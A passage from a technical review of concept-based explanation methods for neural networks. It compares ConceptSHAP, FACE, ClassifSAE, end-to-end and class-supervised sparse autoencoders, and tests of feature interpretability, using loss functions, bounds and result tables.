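ConceptSHAP then divides the completeness score among the concepts with Shapley values, a method from game theory. Each concept's share is the amount it raises completeness when concepts are added one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. Yeh and colleagues motivate the approach with a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of cues is present. Completeness is zero if the explanation omits even one cue. With two such cues, completeness rises only when the second is added, so averaging over both orders gives each cue half the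 score. This division is fair, but the equal shares don't show that neither cue works alone.

### Why a close reconstruction is not enough

Non-negative matrix factorization finds concepts without any labels. It approximates a table of activations A, with one row per image and one column per activation, by a product UWᵀ. Each column of W is a concept, stored as a pattern of activations, and each row of U lists how much of each concept an image contains. No entry may be negative, so concepts can only add to one another. ICE and CRAFT, two earlier methods of this kind, choose U and W only to bring UWᵀ close to A. *FACE* adds a second term to the loss:

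½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the classifier's list of class probabilities for the original activations, and q is the list for the rebuilt ones. KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two lists are identical, and λ sets its weight.

The extra term is needed because equal errors in two activations can have very different effects on the prediction. Suppose a logit is 20 times one activation and doesn't depend on another. An error of 0.5 in the first activation shifts the logit by 10, while the same error in the second doesn't change it. A factorization that only minimizes the total error penalizes both errors equally.

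From a similar example, *FACE* concludes that a low reconstruction error offers no control over the predictions. This is too strong. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, prove that

prediction error ≤ L × reconstruction error

where both errors are root mean squares over the images and L is a limit on how much the remaining layers can magnify a change in the activations. In the example L is 20, so an error of 0.5 can shift the logit by at most 10. A perfect reconstruction therefore guarantees a perfect prediction. For an imperfect one, the bound assumes that every error falls where it does the most damage, so it may be far too loose to be useful.

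Limiting the divergence gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on L. By Pinsker's inequality,

Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ| ≤ √(2 · KL(p ‖ q))

The gains and losses in probability add up to zero, so no single class can change by more than half of the left side. A divergence of 0.02 limits the change for any class to 0.10, and a divergence of 0.22 limits it to 0.33.

The method achieved roughly the second figure on ImageNet with ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network, so the guarantee there is weak. On CelebA, a set of portraits that the classifier sorted into only four classes, the divergence was 0.021. The ImageNet results below come from 10,000 images in ten classes, with 25 concepts per class.

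| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | ICE | CRAFT | *FACE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| Divergence between predictions (lower is better) | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| Concept insertion (higher is better) | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |
| Concept deletion (higher is better) | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| Concentration of importance (higher means fewer dominant concepts) | 0.537 | 0.835 | 0.895 |

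ICE has the best reconstruction but the worst match to the predictions, as one would expect from the argument about unequal errors. With CRAFT's reconstruction, the classifier's accuracy fell to 40 percent on pictures of trains that it had originally labelled correctly, while the reconstruction with the divergence term kept every label in the classes tested.

The insertion and deletion scores test causal faithfulness like the insertion and deletion tests for heatmaps, but with concepts in place of pixels. The researchers rank the concepts by importance and record the classifier's accuracy as they remove them from the hidden layer one by one, or add them to a blank layer in the same order. A high deletion score means that accuracy falls sharply early on, and a high insertion score means that it recovers early.

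These tests go further than anything Qi and colleagues could do with x-features, but they don't detect the degenerate solution, in which one concept holds all the evidence for "rabbit" and the other 24 hold nothing useful. Deleting that concept would destroy the prediction, inserting it would restore the prediction, and importance would be as concentrated as possible, so all three scores would be excellent. The reconstruction term does discourage this solution. In the comparison with CRAFT, the divergence falls by only 0.02 while the deletion score rises by 0.14, and more concentrated concepts could account for part of that rise.

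The weight λ needs tuning for each dataset. On ImageNet and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, a value of 10⁻⁵ was enough, and values above about 1,000 made the deletion and insertion scores drop sharply. On CelebA, the scores kept improving until λ reached about 100,000. On ImageNet and COCO, both scores also rose steeply as the number of concepts increased from 5 to 25, then levelled off. Five concepts that combine only by addition seem to be too few, which fits the Lasso results on birds and rooms.

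Nobody has tested these concepts with people, and the method suits only convolutional networks. All the images were correctly classified, so the results don't show how well the concepts explain mistakes. One example suggests that mistaken assumptions are a danger. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's main concept was hair, as expected, while the concept found with the divergence term covered facial features.

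### ClassifSAE and the price of readable concepts

For text classifiers built on language models, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) introduced ClassifSAE in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads the hidden layer at a single token, the one that gathers the information about the whole text. Its loss has three main parts:

- The autoencoder has to rebuild the activations from ten active features.
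- A small classifier, trained at the same time, has to reproduce the language model's predicted label from a chosen subset of the features.
- A penalty applies to any feature that is active on more than a tenth of the texts in a batch.

After training, only the subset counts as the explanation. In the experiments it had 20 features.

ClassifSAE is the later method closest in spirit to the sparse reconstruction autoencoder. Information irrelevant to the prediction can take up room in x-features, but in ClassifSAE it can go into features outside the subset used for the explanation. The researchers then discard those features.

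Le Bail and colleagues test the result by rebuilding the activations from the 20 features alone, running the rest of the language model, and reporting how often the predicted label stays the same. They then remove one concept at a time and count how often the label flips, using only the texts in which that concept is active. This restriction matters for rare concepts. If a concept is active in 2 percent of texts and removing it flips the label in half of them, its flip rate is 50 percent by this count, but would be 1 percent over the whole dataset.

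For interpretability, they collect the texts that activate a concept and measure how similar in meaning they are, using a separate model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. They tested seven language models on four tasks, such as sorting news by topic and judging the sentiment of tweets. Averaged over all of these, the results are:

| 20 concepts each | Labels unchanged | Labels flipped when a concept is removed | Similarity of activating texts | Share of texts that activate a concept |
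|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |

Preserving a network's predictions is not enough to make a good explanation. Independent component analysis preserves 98 percent of the predicted labels, but its components are active on every text, and removing one rarely has much effect.

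HI-Concept has the largest causal effect, as expected, because its loss includes a proxy for the flip rate. Its concepts are less coherent than ConceptSHAP's on all seven models. ClassifSAE has the most coherent concepts and the second-largest effect on average. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods don't reconcile causality with interpretability.

This trade-off is less consistent across models than in the averages. On the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, removing a ClassifSAE concept flipped 17.6 percent of labels, compared with only 7.3 percent for a HI-Concept concept, so ClassifSAE did better on both measures. On Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, even the standard sparse autoencoder had a slightly higher flip rate than ClassifSAE.

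Part of the trade-off may also come from how broad the concepts are. A HI-Concept concept is active in about half of the texts, and half of a news collection is bound to be more varied than a tenth of it. The third part of ClassifSAE's loss keeps its concepts narrow, which probably raises the similarity score whether or not people would find the concepts clearer. Comparing the methods at equal activation rates, or with human readers, would help separate the effect of narrowness from that of clarity.

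On news articles with Llama 3.1, ClassifSAE trained in 14 minutes, compared with 46 for ConceptSHAP and 84 for HI-Concept. It is faster because it learns from stored labels and doesn't have to run the language model's later layers during training.

### End-to-end sparse autoencoders

A general language model outputs a probability for every possible next token rather than choosing among a few labels. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders to preserve this output. They replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's version, ran the rest of the model, and minimized the divergence between the new probabilities and the original ones. The loss consists of this divergence and a penalty on active features, with no term for reconstructing the layer itself.

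"Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning" compared autoencoders that reduced GPT-2 small's performance by about the same amount when inserted at its sixth layer. The standard autoencoder needed 69 active features per token, while the end-to-end version needed 28. The standard one therefore seems to use much of its capacity on patterns that have little effect on the model's output.

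The end-to-end version had a serious flaw, however. It nearly preserved the original model's output but produced very different activations in the later layers. Two training runs with different random seeds also produced quite different features. These results directly support the concern that a module can match a model's outputs while computing them differently.

Braun and colleagues largely fixed this by adding a term that keeps the activations in all later layers close to the originals. The new version used 37 active features per token, did slightly less damage to the network's predictions, and learned similar features in different runs. Its features scored at least as high as the standard ones on an automated interpretability test. It takes 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as a standard autoencoder.

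The explanation network bypasses the later layers completely, so it can't use the same remedy.

### Training on known classes or concepts

*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) has nearly the same name as ClassifSAE but a different purpose. It trains a sparse autoencoder on activations from CLIP, a model that relates images to text, together with ImageNet's class labels. A learned table assigns each of the 16,384 features to classes, and the loss is lower when an image activates features assigned to its class. No term in the loss compares any model's predictions, so the features reflect human-assigned labels rather than a classifier's decisions, including its errors.

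The class signal makes the reconstruction worse. The main version explains 93.4 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 97.3 percent for a comparable autoencoder without labels. The active features and the table together identify the correct class out of 1,000 for 75 to 80 percent of images, depending on the version. A standard autoencoder with a table computed afterwards reaches 76 percent, so the gain in accuracy is small.

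ClasSAE is more useful for editing. One test removes the features assigned to a class and gives a high score if a simple classifier for that class fails while those for other classes keep working. With 600 features removed, the best version of ClasSAE scored 0.52, compared with 0.43 for the best earlier design. With 20 removed, that version scored 0.06, while several earlier designs scored more than 0.40. The evidence for a class is evidently spread over hundreds of features, which works for erasing the class but not for explaining a prediction in a sentence like "goldfinch because of B, C and D".

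People who already know which concepts they want to test can supervise those directly. *Concept-SAE*, by Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), reserves some features for named concepts, such as "beard", and leaves others free to learn the rest. Other AI models label whether each concept is present in an image and where. On portraits, the reserved features reconstructed the face better than the background, with a background error up to 1.47 times the error on the face. For an earlier method without location labels, the ratio was about 1. Reserving features for named concepts gives up the main advantage of unnamed features, since only the free features could learn a concept nobody thought of, like the kitchen lamps.

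### Testing features against human annotations

Most of these methods come with scores that need no human judgement. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, checked whether such scores can be trusted. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 features, on activations from two vision models. The images came from COCO and the bird dataset that Qi and colleagues used, in which annotators marked attributes such as breast colour and pattern.

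The researchers first looked for the feature, or group of up to three features, whose activity best matches each annotated attribute. But a feature that matches spotted breasts might actually be responding to grass, if spotted birds usually sit in it. So they also had an image generator change one attribute at a time, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. A feature that represents spots should switch on after this change.

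An untrained autoencoder with random weights provides a simple check on any interpretability score, since a useful score should be much lower for it than for a trained one. Three existing measures failed this check on the bird data:

- One score for how consistently a feature responds to a single concept was nearly the same for trained autoencoders, untrained ones and random numbers, on both datasets.
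- Another score of that kind failed on birds but worked on COCO.
- A measure of whether similar images stay close together was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

Only the two new tests separated trained from untrained autoencoders in every case. The people who designed the tests also chose this comparison, so it would be good to see others repeat it. The overlap and locality scores for x-features should also be checked this way, using heatmaps from an untrained encoder.

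Larger autoencoders weren't reliably better. On birds, one common type (TopK) matched the annotations more closely as it grew to 2,048 features, but its response to the edited images peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. On COCO, three of the four types responded less well to edits at the largest sizes, although they matched the annotations as well as before or better. The fourth, the Matryoshka design, kept improving up to 2,048 features but had lower scores overall. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes. All the autoencoders also matched the attributes much less well than simple classifiers trained on the same activations, so the layer contained a lot of information people care about that no small group of features captured.

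The edited photographs would be a good test for x-features. Someone could recolour a goldfinch's forehead and check whether the "red forehead" x-feature falls, whether the other four stay the same, and whether the classifier's logit and the rebuilt logit change by the same amount. This would test both the x-feature's name and the causal claim without a heatmap.

Deleting features also has pitfalls. In many language models, a few activations are so large that nearly all the variance lies along one direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that an autoencoder for the model Qwen 2.5 explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside that direction.

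They also ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the prediction. In five of ten models, about 44 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Several features together reconstruct the dominant direction, and their components in other directions cancel out. Removing one of these features disrupts that cancellation and harms the prediction, even if the feature doesn't correspond to anything in particular.

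Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top features that recur to 73–99.5 percent in the affected models. Anyone who uses a deletion test to rank a language model's features should therefore repeat it on a second autoencoder before trusting the ranking.

Correlated concepts are also difficult for sparse autoencoders. In experiments on handwritten digits, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that standard designs favour nearly orthogonal features, much as an explicit orthogonality penalty would, and so struggle with features that resemble one another.

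### Independent replication and choosing a method

A brief literature search found no reproduction of the sparse reconstruction autoencoder by an outside group. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues used the module in their naming study, but Qi was one of them. The comparisons for *FACE* and ClassifSAE don't include the method, so no published results compare it with its successors on the same model and data. A replication should compare the x-features as well as the logit errors.

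This makes it hard to recommend the sparse reconstruction autoencoder as a first choice today. Its remaining advantage is that none of the later methods has been shown to match a score as closely with only five numbers. Someone who needs an explanation that short can still use it, with several training runs and a test on edited images. For most other purposes, being able to remove a concept and rerun the model matters more than having a short list. Merged concepts and leakage remain possible with every method in the table.

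| Method | Number of features | Encoder | How it preserves predictions | Possible causal tests | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reconstruction autoencoder | 5 to 7 per module | Nonlinear, several layers | Matches the logit with a weighted sum of x-features | Edit the image or the hidden layer and compare the two logits | A very short explanation of one score, for experts to name and check |
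| ConceptSHAP | Chosen by the user; 20 in the comparison above | Linear, with a threshold | Trains concepts to recover correct labels through the model's later layers | Leave concepts out and rerun the later layers | Checking whether a set of concepts is sufficient |
| *FACE* | 25 per class | No trained encoder; a non-negative fit to linear patterns | Limits the divergence between original and rebuilt predictions | Delete or insert concepts in the hidden layer | Convolutional image classifiers |
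| ClassifSAE | 20 kept from a larger set | Linear, keeping the strongest features | A small classifier reproduces the predicted labels | Remove a concept and rerun the language model | Text classifiers, when readable concepts matter most |
| End-to-end sparse autoencoder | 15,000 to 22,000 in use, about 30 to 40 active per token | Linear, with negative values set to zero | Limits the divergence between output probabilities; the better version also matches later layers | Remove or change features and rerun the model | Studying what affects a language model's output in general |
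| ClasSAE | 16,384, about 380 active per image | Linear, keeping the strongest features | It doesn't; it learns from class labels | Remove a class's features and test simple classifiers | Erasing or editing known classes |
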